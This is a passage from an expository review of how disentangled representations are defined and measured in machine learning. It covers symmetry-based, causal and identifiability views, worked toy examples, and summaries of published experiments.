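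A more basic objection is that many changes in the world are not symmetries of this kind. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues mention an agent that eats an item it has collected and may be unable to undo the action. Turning a solid object hides part of it, so the new image may not contain enough information to recover the old one. Higgins and colleagues reply that an observer who can move around can recover what was hidden, but this does not address the eaten item. Object identity is also hard to treat as a symmetry, since no natural transformation turns a chair into an aeroplane and, when repeated, leads back to a chair.

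Tonnaer and colleagues avoid the problem of identity by leaving it out of the group. On two collections of objects photographed or rendered from known angles, they represented rotation with a circle and identity with five ordinary latents, and their method still scored well on rotation. *Algebras of actions in an agent's representations of the world* (Dean, Alonso and Mondragón, 2023) handles irreversible actions by dropping the requirement that actions form a group. It extends equivariance and the disentangling condition to other algebras of actions, and shows that separate parts of an algebra can each have their own equivariance condition. In theory, the definition can then cover irreversible actions, but the paper presents only a mathematical framework, with applications left to others.

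Other symmetries hold only in some places. *Groupoid-Based Internal State Representations for Reinforcement Learning with Local Symmetries* (Opperman, Alonso and Mondragón, 2026) replaces the group with a groupoid, in which every transformation is reversible but two of them combine only if one starts where the other ends. The paper's agent shares what it learns between locally equivalent states. It learned faster than standard Q-learning, a basic trial-and-error method, in large and dense environments with strong partial symmetries. This supports using local symmetry for learning, but it doesn't test whether latents keep factors apart.

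Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Deny (2021), in *Addressing the Topological Defects of Disentanglement via Distributed Operators*, identify a problem that arises even when the changes form a group. Take an equilateral triangle with a tiny dent in one corner. A turn of 120° produces almost the same image, yet the subspace for rotation has to place the two images far apart, so the encoder's output must change abruptly. They prove that no continuous encoder can put a finite group of transformations in its own subspace for all possible images. A dataset without symmetric objects could avoid the exact contradiction, but ordinary test data includes such objects, like the square in dSprites, which looks the same after every quarter turn.

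Experiments by Bouchacourt and colleagues support the same conclusion. Variational autoencoders trained on rotated images of a handwritten 4 mostly captured the rotation in one latent. When trained on all ten digits, they spread the effect of rotation across the latents, and it didn't fit into any small subspace. Bouchacourt and colleagues also trained a model with a built-in rotation of two latents on 2,000 simple shapes with known angles, but even this model replaced many shapes with a stereotyped one. They concede that a larger model might do better in practice. Their own solution is to give each transformation an operator that can change every latent, which also works for transformations that don't commute. This keeps the transformations distinct but gives up the separate subspaces, which are the part of the definition that a human reader could use most directly.

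### Which decomposition?

A representation is disentangled only with respect to a decomposition, and the definition doesn't choose one. Some freedom here is useful, since one task may call for treating position as a single factor and another as two. But a group can also split in ways that nobody would want. C₁₀ is the direct product of a group of order 2 and one of order 5, so a code that stores whether the column is odd or even in one subspace, and its remainder after division by 5 in another, is disentangled with respect to that split. (Higgins and colleagues illustrate the point with a cycle of length four, which does not in fact split this way.)

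Mixing can arise in the same way. Suppose the object has ten colours c on a cycle, and consider only its column x and its colour. Let the two basic moves be "change colour" and "step right and change colour together". They generate the same group as before, again as a direct product. The code (x, c − x), with the difference wrapping around at 10, now counts as disentangled, although its second latent depends on both column and colour.

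Higgins and colleagues acknowledge that such decompositions are possible but call them unnatural. They expect an agent to find the natural ones by acting in the world and noticing what stays the same, but they leave the method to future work. This is a large omission because the definition was meant to replace a vague notion of generative factor, and having to choose a natural decomposition brings back much of that vagueness.

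### Learning from observed moves

Caselles-Dupré and colleagues prove that a representation learned from unordered still images alone can be right for one world and wrong for another. They describe an agent that changes colour in the order red, green, blue, and another that goes red, blue, green. Both worlds produce the same images, but the same symmetry acts differently in each. In practice, images do give some hints. Higgins and colleagues trained a relative of β-VAE on pictures of their grid and found latents close to position and colour, but the latents didn't wrap around. In their 2022 review, Higgins and colleagues concede that such methods often lose this cyclic structure and don't optimise directly for symmetry.

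The alternative is to train on transitions, each an image, an action and the next image. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues gave each action a matrix that could change only two of four latents, and trained the matrices together with the encoder to predict the next latents. This worked on their grid, but the designer had to decide beforehand which latents each action could change. Tonnaer and colleagues confirmed the result on the original grid, with a mean score of 0.012 on their measure, but could not get reasonable results from the method on their own datasets.

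Quessard, Barrett and Clements (2020), in *Learning Disentangled Representations and Group Structure of Dynamical Environments*, removed the need to know the group. They built each action's matrix from one rotation for each pair of latents, which makes six rotations for four latents, and learned the angles. A penalty on all but the largest angle pushed each action towards a single rotation. On a ten-by-ten grid, vertical steps became 36° rotations in one plane and horizontal steps became 36° rotations in another, as in the plain circle code. The penalty would also have allowed 108° rotations, because it does not apply to the largest angle.

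They then removed visual hints by replacing each image with a list of zeros and a single 1 marking the object's cell, so neighbouring positions had nothing in common. The methods that learned from still observations found no structure, while the one that learned from transitions still recovered the grid. On images of a teapot with six rotation actions and two colour actions, the transition method put all the rotations into three latents and the colours into two others, as the definition requires. Separation also helped with prediction. On a smaller grid, errors over long sequences of moves grew more slowly with the penalty than without it. All these environments had exact symmetries. The number of rotations also grows with the square of the number of latents, so larger scenes would need a lot of computation.

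Tonnaer and colleagues showed that a method can work with few labelled transitions if it is given the group. They added their measure as a training penalty for a limited number of image pairs with known transformations, and their method scored well on all their datasets. None of the traditional methods they tested, including β-VAE and FactorVAE, did well on all of them. Their method scored low on MIG, as expected when each cyclic factor takes up two latents.

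Recent methods differ in how much the designer must specify. *Learning Abstract World Models with a Group-Structured Latent Space* (2025) uses a list of the latents that each action should leave unchanged, and penalises any change in them. *Learning Group Actions In Disentangled Latent Image Representations* (2025) instead learns which latents a transformation affects. *Geometric Priors for Generalizable World Models via Vector Symbolic Architecture* (2026) represents each state as a list of points on circles, and each action as a list of angles by which to rotate them. These rotations always commute, so the scheme cannot fully capture three-dimensional rotation. Its equivariance condition also allows one action to rotate every circle at once, so it preserves the symmetry without requiring a separate subspace for each factor.

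## The view that a latent should respond to interventions on one factor only

Like the symmetry view, the causal definition is about how the latents change when something in the world changes, but it doesn't need groups. The test is to hold the factor a latent is meant to carry at a chosen value and force the other factors to change. If the latent moves, it mixes factors. Suter, Miladinović and colleagues (2018), in *Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms*, turned this test into a definition and a score. Reddy, Godfrey L and Balasubramanian (2021), in *On Causally Disentangled Representations*, adopted the definition and extended it from the encoder to the decoder.

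### Disentangled variables

The test presupposes that factors can change separately, so Suter and colleagues start with the world and come to the latents later. They call the process that generates the data disentangled if it has this form:

C ← N_C

Gᵢ ← fᵢ(some of C, Nᵢ), for each factor i

x ← g(G₁, …, G_K, N_x)

C stands for common causes, the Gs for the generative factors, x for the image and the Ns for independent sources of noise. Each arrow means that the right-hand side determines the left. A factor may depend on common causes and on its own noise, but never on another factor. Forcing one factor to a new value cuts its link to the common causes and does not change the other factors, as with the factory toys.

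Suter and colleagues have a similar case in mind, a robot that trains on objects from a 3D printer that can make some shapes only in certain colours. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, use foot length and body height, which are correlated partly because both depend on age and sex. People can still imagine a tall person with small feet. (Factors that cause one another don't fit this form and need a more general treatment.)

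### Disentangled representations

The world determines whether the factors are disentangled, but an encoder can still mix disentangled factors in its representation. The size and brightness of the factory toys can change separately whichever code someone uses to describe them, but the mixed code still combines them.

Suter and colleagues measure mixing with the *post-interventional disagreement*, or PIDA. For a latent mⱼ and a factor Gᵢ, it compares the latent's mean under two interventions:

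PIDA = d( E[mⱼ | do(Gᵢ ← gᵢ)], E[mⱼ | do(Gᵢ ← gᵢ, G₋ᵢ ← g₋ᵢ)] ).

G₋ᵢ stands for all factors except Gᵢ, and d is a distance. The left-hand mean comes from setting Gᵢ and letting the other factors vary as usual. The right-hand mean comes from setting Gᵢ to the same value and forcing the others to particular values as well. EMPIDA, the *expected maximal* PIDA, takes the most damaging values of the other factors and then averages over the values of Gᵢ:

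EMPIDA = average over gᵢ of [ maximum over g₋ᵢ of PIDA ].

Marconato and colleagues define a representation as disentangled if every latent has some factor with which its EMPIDA is exactly 0. They prove that this is equivalent to their first condition for alignment.

We can calculate EMPIDA for the mixed code, using the absolute difference as the distance. For an object of size 0.25, the mean of m1 is (0.25 + 0.5)/2 = 0.375 when brightness varies as usual, since the mean brightness is 0.5. Forcing the brightness to 1 gives m1 = 0.625, and forcing it to 0 gives m1 = 0.125. Both differ from the mean by 0.25, which is the largest possible disagreement. This maximum is the same for every size, so EMPIDA is 0.25. The result is also 0.25 for m2, and when we hold brightness fixed and vary size instead.

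In the plain code, an object of size 0.25 has m1 = 0.25 at every brightness, so EMPIDA is 0. In the shuffled code, it has m1 = 0.95 at every brightness, so EMPIDA is also 0. The shuffled code counts as perfectly disentangled because the definition requires that only size affects m1 and places no condition on how m1 responds to size.

The mixed code satisfied the symmetry definition but fails this one. Duplicate latents pass, as do the sine and cosine of an angle, because each responds to only one factor. A latent that never changes also passes, so the definition must be combined with a requirement that the latents carry information.

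Marconato and colleagues made one change to PIDA itself, replacing the distance between means with any measure of difference between whole distributions. This matters for noisy encoders. If m1 equals the size plus noise, and the noise is wider for dim objects, brightness affects the spread of m1 but not its mean, so comparing means misses the dependence.

### The interventional robustness score

EMPIDA depends on a latent's scale, so Suter and colleagues divide it by the latent's largest deviation from its overall mean when every factor is free to change. The *interventional robustness score* is

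IRS = 1 − EMPIDA / (largest deviation from the mean).

For the mixed code, m1 has a mean of 0.5 and ranges from 0 to 1, so the largest deviation is 0.5 and the score is 1 − 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. A latent's disentanglement score is its highest IRS across the factors. In the table, both latents of each code have the same values.

| Code | EMPIDA, own factor fixed | EMPIDA, other factor fixed | Disentanglement score |
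|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Mixed | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Shuffled | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

The score is sensitive to rare events because it uses the worst case. Suppose a latent copies the size of every object except the brightest 1 per cent, for which it is 0. Its mutual information with brightness is only about 0.08 bits, compared with 0.72 for the mixed code's m1, yet its robustness score is 0.02. A score this strict is reasonable for a robot that has to grasp any object it encounters. But someone who inspects a few dozen images to name the latent would probably call it "size" and rarely be wrong.

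The robustness score can also make the opposite error and be high for a latent that mixes factors. The packed code writes a size level and a brightness level as the tens and units digits of one number. For a given size, brightness can move that number by at most 4.5 from its mean, while the number's largest deviation overall is 49.5, so the robustness score is 0.91. The code's DCI score is 0. The robustness score measures how far the other factors move a latent, and they can move it very little even when it fully encodes them.

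Suter and colleagues scored five kinds of variational autoencoder, each with ten latents, on dSprites. β-TCVAE came first on robustness, with 0.72, and last on DCI disentanglement, with 0.16. Part of this difference comes from averaging, because β-TCVAE used few of its latents and their DCI average gave the inactive ones full weight. But the two scores also differed for single latents. In DIP-VAE, another method that encourages independent latents, one latent varied almost linearly with the size of the shape. It ranked in the top 18 per cent of all latents by DCI but in the bottom 4 per cent by robustness, because changing the position or rotation could shift it considerably.

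Reddy and colleagues object that a single latent can hold two highly correlated factors without the robustness score exposing it. They also found that a model can score well after very little training, while its reconstructions are still bad. They proposed two further measures. *Unconfoundedness* assigns each factor a set of latents and checks whether the sets overlap:

UC = 1 − average over images and pairs of factors of |Zᵢ ∩ Zⱼ| / |Zᵢ ∪ Zⱼ|,

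where Zᵢ is the set for factor i. The packed code scores 0 if both factors get its one informative latent. But the designer chooses how many latents each factor gets, and a bad choice distorts the result. With two latents per factor, even the plain code would score 0, because it has only two latents to share out.

Their other measure, *counterfactual generativeness*, tests the decoder. It changes the latents assigned to one factor, decodes the result, and uses a trained classifier to check whether that factor changed in the image. It then changes all the other latents, which should leave that factor unchanged. The ideal score is 1.

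To test these measures, Reddy and colleagues made CANDLE, a collection of 12,546 rendered scenes with six factors and built-in common causes, so that, for example, very large objects never appear indoors. On CANDLE, FactorVAE scored 0.88 on robustness but only 0.15 on DCI disentanglement, 0.13 on unconfoundedness and 0.26 on counterfactual generativeness. The models had trouble reconstructing the foreground objects against complex backgrounds. This may explain the high robustness score, because latents that encode little information about an object hardly change when the object does.

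A latent can also predict only one factor but affect several when it is changed. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) showed this with two small language models in *From Isolation to Entanglement*. They generated sentences with four known factors (voice, tense, sentiment and subject area) and used sparse autoencoders, which re-express a model's internal numbers as a longer list of latents with few active at a time. Most latents predicted only one factor, so DCI disentanglement was high. They then set the latent most correlated with each factor to a high value and measured the effect on the model's final layer. Many unrelated factors changed too. They divided the change in the intended factor by the summed changes in the others. For one common type of autoencoder on the smaller model, this ratio averaged about 0.3, which means the unintended changes together were roughly three times as large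 as the intended one.

Interactions between latents did not cause this, since the effect of forcing two latents at once was almost exactly the sum of their separate effects. The sentences were simple and had only four labelled factors, so the experiment can't show how common the problem is in ordinary text. It does show that testing the encoder can't replace testing the output when the goal is to control a model through its latents.

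### Content and style

Many applications don't need every factor in a separate latent. A program that recognises objects needs latents that lighting doesn't affect, but it may not matter if they mix shape and size. *Content-style separation* adapts the definition to this case by dividing the factors into content, which matters to the task, and style, which doesn't. A representation separates the two if it has a block of latents whose EMPIDA is 0 when all the content factors are held fixed, meaning that changes in style don't affect the block.

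The condition requires that the content block not depend on style, but it allows the other latents to depend on content. Suppose size s is the content and brightness b is the style, and take the code m1 = s, m2 = (s + b)/2. Brightness does not affect m1, so the code separates content from style, although m2 still depends on size. If brightness is the content instead, the same code fails, because a change in size changes both latents. The condition suits a program that reads only the content block, since content in the other latents does not affect it, but it suits a person less well if they also want to read those latents.

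The content block may also mix its own factors. If size and brightness are both content and the background is style, a code that mixes size and brightness passes as long as the background doesn't affect it.

Biologists face a related problem when they want to separate what cells share across treatments, patients or species from what is specific to each. In *Variational Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Slavutsky, Beker and colleagues (2025) observe that existing methods sometimes let the condition-specific block of latents become uninformative, or assume independence that the data don't have. Their method reconstructs the data from both the shared and condition-specific blocks, which forces each to remain informative.

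### Training on correlated factors

If factors can be correlated and still be disentangled, a good training method should separate them on correlated data. Chen and colleagues had tested this only with two factors and mild bias. Träuble and colleagues ran a much larger study, with 4,260 models. They sampled training images from dSprites, 3DShapes and MPI3D (images of a robot arm) so that one pair of factors lay close to a straight line. A parameter σ set the typical distance from the line as a fraction of the factors' range, so a smaller σ meant a stronger correlation. They trained six variational methods, including β-VAE, FactorVAE and β-TCVAE, with six settings and five random starts each.

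Träuble and colleagues had a theoretical reason to expect mixed latents. They prove that, with correlated factors and an independent prior, a model can reach the best possible likelihood only if its latents mix the factors. The toy factories, for example, rarely make large dim toys. If each latent copied one factor, a model with an independent prior would generate such toys as often as if size and brightness were unrelated, so it would fit the data worse than a model with mixed latents.

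They measured how hard it was to separate each pair of factors in the latents, where a higher score means more mixing:

| Correlated pair | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | No correlation | Typical other pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3DShapes: object size and viewing angle | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.08 to 0.09 |
| dSprites: rotation and horizontal position | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
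| MPI3D: two movements of the arm | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 to 0.16 |

The effect was large on 3DShapes and modest on the other two datasets. In the strongly correlated 3DShapes models, one latent typically followed the direction in which both factors increased and another followed the direction across it, as in the mixed code. Disentanglement scores averaged over all factors tended to hide this mixing because the uncorrelated factors were still well separated.

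Träuble and colleagues give three reasons why a model should separate factors that nearly always occur together. Correlations change from one population to another, people want to vary one factor while holding the other fixed, and mixing can carry a protected attribute such as sex into decisions where it doesn't belong. The mixed latents still had some use, since one model could reconstruct combinations of size and angle that had never occurred in its training data.

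Träuble and colleagues repaired much of the mixing with a few labels. They fitted a linear regression from the two latents most involved to the two true factors, then replaced those latents with the regression's predictions. With 100 labelled images, the 3DShapes score fell from 0.38 to 0.17 at the strongest correlation and from 0.26 to 0.10 at the next strongest. With 10,000 labels, the score at the strongest correlation fell only to 0.15. The linear repair failed when the mixing involved more than two latents, or when a factor such as colour had no natural order.

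Training on pairs of images that differed in one factor worked better still. The method estimates which latents the two images share and averages them, without using labels for the factor that changed. The resulting models often reached a perfect DCI score, regardless of how strong the correlation was.

Even when a model is trained with labels, a latent can respond to more than one factor if the images are noisy. Funke, Vicol and colleagues (2021), in *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts*, considered two factors with a correlation of 0.8, each observed with some noise. If we call the factors size and brightness, the best linear estimate of size was 0.81 times the observed size plus 0.14 times the observed brightness. Using brightness improves the estimate because large objects tend to be bright, but it also makes the size latent respond to brightness. The estimates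 explained 91.9 per cent of the variance in the training data and 87.6 per cent once the correlation was removed.

Forcing the two latents to be independent made the estimates worse, at 69.8 and 65.0 per cent, because accurate estimates of correlated factors must also be correlated. Funke and colleagues instead required the latents to be independent *given* the true value of either factor. This removed the borrowed information but kept the real correlation, and the estimates explained 90.9 per cent in both cases.

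Other methods also try to avoid the independence assumption without conditioning on labels. *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* (2022) requires only that every combination of latent values be possible, however rare. This rules out the mixed code, because m1 = 0 forces m2 to be 0, but allows the plain code for the factory toys as long as a few toys are both large and dim. Adding this requirement to existing methods improved disentanglement by over 60 per cent in relative terms on some benchmarks. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) trains a model so that recombined latents still give valid images. With one to three correlated pairs of factors in 3DShapes, the model's DCI score fell from 0.84 to about 0.80, which is within the variation between its three runs.

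Even the right labels can miss part of the correlation. *Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations* (2026) considers data in which one labelled value covers several distinct patterns. For instance, if people walk in different ways, the label "walking" doesn't record those differences, which may still reveal who is walking.

### When nobody can intervene

The practical objection to the causal definition is that people can seldom perform the interventions it relies on. A researcher can re-render a sprite at a different size, but can't lengthen the feet of everyone in a collection of photographs.

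Suter and colleagues reply that labelled observations can replace interventions if the factors don't cause one another. Suppose the two factories made 40 large bright toys, 10 large dim ones, 10 small bright ones and 40 small dim ones, and that m2 is 1 for bright toys and 0 for dim ones. The average of m2 is 0.8 among large toys and 0.2 among small ones, so m2 seems to respond to size. But half of all the toys are bright, and the large toys can be made to match that proportion by giving the dim ones four times the weight of the bright ones. Their average then becomes 0.5. Giving the small bright toys four times the weight of the small dim ones also produces an average of 0.5, which shows that size has no effect on m2.

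This works only if every relevant combination occurs in the data. If the factories had made no large dim toys, reweighting could not supply them. The number of combinations also grows exponentially with the number of factors. Suter and colleagues report that the estimate usually works well for sets of one to three factors. Coarser bins need less data but make the score less sensitive.

Natural changes can sometimes replace deliberate interventions. Träuble and colleagues suggest using neighbouring frames from a video of a moving robot arm, between which most factors stay the same. They concede that such pairs may not exist for a person's sex or race. Funke and colleagues instead propose testing whether the latents still predict their factors on data in which the factors are correlated differently. This requires a second sample, but no control over individual objects.

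All these replies except using video frames still need labelled factors, which ordinary photographs lack. DCI and MIG also need these labels, and unlike the causal score, they don't correct for correlations between factors.

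## The view that disentanglement means recovering the true factors

The definitions so far describe a good code from the viewpoint of someone who already knows the factors. Nobody knows the factors behind ordinary photographs, so a model will meet such a definition only by luck, unless the images and the researcher's assumptions together rule out every other code. Two fields make ruling out other codes their central requirement. *Nonlinear independent component analysis* (nonlinear ICA) extends independent component analysis to signals that mix their sources in an unknown, nonlinear way. *Causal representation learning* tries to recover factors that may cause one another, along with the causal links between them. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) justifies the requirement by arguing that if many incompatible lists of factors explain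 the same images equally well, it makes little sense to call one of them the explanation.

### Grades of identifiability

Let g be the true process that turns factors into images, and f an encoder. Applying g and then f gives a map h = f ∘ g from factors to latents. The factors are *identifiable* up to a class of maps if h belongs to that class for every solution that fits the data and the assumptions. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) lists three standard classes, and *Block Disentanglement in CRL* (Acartürk, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) defines a fourth, for blocks.

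| Recovery up to | What h may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Order and scale | Reorder the factors and multiply each by a constant | m1 = 2b, m2 = −s |
| Element-wise change | Reorder the factors and apply a smooth invertible function to each | m1 = b³, m2 = eˢ |
| Affine map | Multiply the list of factors by an invertible matrix and add constants | The mixed code |
| Blocks | Apply any smooth invertible function within a block of factors | Two latents that mix s and b but ignore position |

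Recovery up to order and scale is usually the best achievable grade, since pictures don't determine which latent should come first or which units it should use. The affine grade is weaker because it allows any amount of linear mixing between factors.

Models can agree with each other without recovering the true factors. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) calls a model *statistically* identifiable if repeated training gives the same latents up to a simple map, and *structurally* identifiable if those latents match the hidden factors. Two runs that both produce the mixed code have the same latents, but neither has separated size from brightness.

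### Why independence is not enough

Recall that the mixed code's latents are independent if size and brightness follow independent bell curves with the same spread. To see why, measure both factors from their averages and give each a variance of 1. Their joint density is then

p(s, b) = (1/2π) · exp( −(s² + b²)/2 ),

which depends only on the distance from the centre. Now take the latents m1 = (s + b)/√2 and m2 = (s − b)/√2, which turn the axes by 45° and flip one of them. Squaring and adding gives m1² + m2² = s² + b², so m1 and m2 have the same density as s and b and are also independent. A decoder can undo the mixing, so the mixed latents match the prior and reconstruct the images exactly as well as the true factors do.

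Linear ICA can recover independent factors from a linear mixture if at most one of them follows a bell curve. So if size and brightness are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a linear map can't mix them and keep the results independent. A nonlinear map can still do this by turning each factor into a bell curve, rotating the pair, and turning the results back into evenly spread numbers.

Object A has s = 0.25 and b = 0.80. On a standard bell curve, 25 per cent of values lie below −0.67 and 80 per cent lie below 0.84. The rotation above turns this pair into 0.12 and −1.07. On the same curve, 55 per cent of values lie below 0.12 and 14 per cent lie below −1.07, so the latents are 0.55 and 0.14. Object B has the same b but a size of 0.35, and its latents are 0.63 and 0.19. Changing only the size has changed both latents, even though the latents, like the factors, are independent and evenly spread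 over all objects. We can call these latents the *rotated code*.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, used the same construction to prove a general theorem. For any two or more independent factors u with a probability density, there are infinitely many one-to-one maps h such that h(u) has the same distribution as u, and

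∂hᵢ/∂uⱼ ≠ 0 for all i and j, almost everywhere.

Every latent then responds to every factor. Suppose a method recovers u perfectly from images alone. A world with factors h(u) would produce the same images, so the method would return the same latents there, and each would mix all of that world's factors. The method must therefore be wrong about at least one of the two worlds.

Hyvärinen and Pajunen had obtained a similar result for nonlinear ICA in 1999. Locatello and colleagues added an explicit construction of latents that mix all the factors. Their theorem covers only independent factors, though they expected it to extend to dependent ones. It also allows arbitrary generative processes, while real ones may have structure that a method can exploit. To do so, the method needs an *inductive bias*, a built-in preference for some solutions over others, that suits the data.

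### An experiment with 12,000 models

Locatello and colleagues then tested whether the existing methods had suitable biases. They trained six variational methods, including β-VAE, FactorVAE and β-TCVAE, on seven image collections, using six penalty strengths for each method and 50 random starts for each setting. This produced more than 12,000 models, all with the same architecture and ten latents.

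On average, the choice of method explained 37 per cent of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59 per cent, and the random start accounted for the rest. Models with a bad penalty strength often outscored models with a good one because they had a better random start.

This would matter less if a researcher could train 50 models and pick out the best without labels. Locatello and colleagues tried this using the reconstruction error, the KL term, the overall training score and the estimated total correlation, but found no consistent relation between any of these measures and disentanglement. They also tried choosing the method and penalty strength on one labelled dataset and reusing them on another. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the reused settings did at least as well as picking a model at random.

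| | Same collection | Different collection |
|---|---|---|
| Same metric | 80.7 | 59.3 |
| Different metric | 62.6 | 54.9 |

Since random picking would match or beat itself about half the time, settings chosen elsewhere hardly help.

Stronger penalties generally made the sampled latents less correlated, as intended, but made the means of the encoder's distributions more correlated, and researchers normally use those means as the representation. The exception was a version of DIP-VAE that penalises correlation between the means directly.

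An extended version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), covers more than 14,000 models and eight datasets and reaches the same conclusions. The theorem rules out only a guarantee of success, and some runs did score well. But the experiment showed that nobody could identify those runs without labels. It used only six penalty strengths per method, fixed in advance. Better tuning might have raised some scores, but tuning needs labels too.

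### Extra information that excludes mixed codes

One remedy from nonlinear ICA is an *auxiliary variable*, an observed label such as when or where someone took each image. The factors must be independent for each value of the label, but their distributions must change with it. Suppose two machines make toys whose size and brightness follow independent bell curves centred on 0. Both factors have variance 1 on both machines, except that size has variance 4 on the second. If we know which machine made each toy, we can rule out linear mixing.

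1. Require the latents to be independent with variance 1 on the first machine. Apart from flips, this leaves m1 = s cos θ + b sin θ and m2 = −s sin θ + b cos θ, for some angle θ.
2. On the first machine every θ works equally well, for the reason given above.
3. On the second machine, the covariance of m1 and m2 is sin θ cos θ (Var b − Var s), which is −3 sin θ cos θ.
4. Require the latents to be independent on the second machine too. The covariance must then be 0, so θ can only be 0°, 90°, 180° or 270°.
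5. At each of these angles, every latent is a single factor, possibly with its sign reversed.

A 45° mixture, for example, has a covariance of −1.5 on the second machine, which reveals the mixing. Curved maps can mix factors in many more ways, so the general theorems need more label values. *Beyond ICA* (Wu, 2026) states that the standard results for bell-curve factors need more than twice as many label values as factors, so at least five for size and brightness.

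Wu also proves that the labels can be unnecessary. The factors must follow a mixture of several bell curves, each acting like an unlabelled machine, and the decoder must be affine on each of finitely many regions, as a standard ReLU network is. Under further conditions that rule out coincidental symmetries, the images determine the latents up to an affine map. If the factors are also independent within each bell curve, only the latents' order, scale and a constant shift remain undetermined.

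Pairs of images can exclude mixed codes more directly. If m2 stays the same whenever only size changes, it depends on brightness alone, and if m1 stays the same whenever only brightness changes, it depends on size alone. The rotated code fails this test on objects A and B because both its latents change. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020) proves that, under technical assumptions, pairs are enough if each shares some random subset of the factors, even when nobody records which ones. The same pairs can be used to select good models, which was not possible without labels in the larger experiment.

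In *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019) worked out what three kinds of weak supervision can and cannot guarantee: labels for only some factors, pairs that match in a chosen factor, and pairs ranked by a factor such as object size.

Labels for an ordinary prediction task do not help in the same way, because accurate predictions can't show that the latents are disentangled. *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (Sevetlidis, 2026) points out that one can append any extra number to a classifier's latents without using it in the final layer. The predictions stay the same, but the representation may now contain a latent that mixes several factors.

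Interventions help because they change the distribution of some factors and leave the rest of the process unchanged. Suppose an engineer adjusts a machine so that sizes follow a new distribution q(s) instead of p(s). The ratio of an image's new probability to its old one is q(s)/p(s), because the other terms cancel. This ratio depends only on size, and a classifier trained to distinguish new images from old ones can estimate it without size labels.

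The strongest results of this kind for general nonlinear processes rely on restrictive assumptions, which Acartürk and colleagues list. Each intervention must change exactly one factor and cut it off from its causes. The interventions must come in pairs with sufficiently different effects, the samples must be independent, and the number of factors must be known. Their own theorem allows interventions on unknown groups of factors, but every direct cause of an affected factor must also be affected by some intervention, and the interventions together must change the distribution in as many directions as there are affected factors. It guarantees only that the latents recover the affected factors as a group. If the interventions affect size and brightness but not position, two latents will together capture size and brightness without mixing in position, but each may mix size with brightness. In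 a simulated robot task that broke further assumptions, the method still kept significant information about the affected factors.

### Constraints on the decoder

Another approach makes assumptions about how factors act on images rather than how they are distributed. *Mechanistic Independence* (Matthes, Han and Shen, 2025) develops a family of such assumptions, all of which allow the factors to be correlated. The simplest is that different factors change different pixels. If different blocks of latents also change different pixels in the learned decoder's output, and no factor can be divided into parts that act on separate pixels, then the latents recover the factors up to the order of the blocks and an invertible map within each block. The proof is by contradiction. If a factor were spread over two blocks, those blocks would divide it into parts that act on separate pixels, which the second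 condition rules out.

Two objects in separate parts of an image satisfy this condition, but the size and brightness of a single object do not, because both affect the pixels at its edge. For these, the theorem guarantees at most that they can be recovered together as one block.

A weaker condition, based on sparsity, allows the sets of pixels affected by two factors to overlap, provided neither set contains the other. It also requires the learned decoder to have no more links between latents and pixels than the true decoder. For example, if one factor affects pixels 1 to 3 and another affects pixels 3 to 5, the true decoder has six links. If each of the two latents changed both factors, each would normally affect all five pixels, making ten links, which is more than the condition allows.

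Our running example fails this condition too. Growing an object slightly changes only the pixels at its edge, while brightening it changes every pixel it covers, including those at the edge. In the code m1 = s − b, m2 = b, changing m1 alone changes only the size, while changing m2 alone changes both factors but affects no more pixels than brightening does. This code is therefore as sparse as the plain one, although m1 depends on both factors.

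Simon and colleagues require factors to change the image in perpendicular directions:

(∂x/∂uᵢ) · (∂x/∂uⱼ) = 0 for i ≠ j.

We can check this by multiplying the two changes pixel by pixel and seeing whether the products sum to zero. Simon and colleagues prove that this *functional orthogonality*, together with a technical condition on how factors interact, identifies independent factors up to an element-wise change if at most one follows a bell curve. The argument is short for decoders that preserve all angles. The map between the latents of two such solutions must also preserve angles, and because the factors are independent, it preserves volume too once each latent is rescaled. A map that preserves both is a rotation, possibly with a shift or a flip, so linear ICA can then separate the factors. For dependent factors, they also require every combination of factor values to be possible.

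Locatello and colleagues proved that unsupervised disentanglement needs an inductive bias, and functional orthogonality is one. Simon and colleagues therefore overstate the conflict when they present their result as a challenge to the claim that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible. The result is still valuable because it holds without labels or independence. They also confirmed it with networks trained to have nearly orthogonal effects, and they suggest that variational autoencoders sometimes succeed because their training encourages the same property.

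It is less clear how many everyday concepts meet the condition. Even the width s and brightness b of a square on a black background don't meet it. Increasing either one makes the edge pixels brighter, so the sum of products is positive. The latents s and s · b do have perpendicular effects, but s · b mixes the factors, and the two latents can't take every combination of values because s · b never exceeds s. So neither code satisfies all the assumptions.

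### When the assumptions are only roughly right

Nelson and colleagues replace exact recovery with *near-identifiability*, where the latents from two ideal training runs may differ by up to an error ε after a simple map. For an autoencoder, the error depends on how much the decoder distorts small distances. If it stretches or shrinks them by a factor of at most 1 + L, the latents agree up to a rotation, reflection and shift, with

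ε = constant × √(2L + L²).

The square root makes the bound sensitive to small distortions. With L = 0.01, the bound is 0.14 times the constant. Applying linear ICA to the latents then removes the rotation and leaves only their order and signs undetermined. The error stays small if ε is small.

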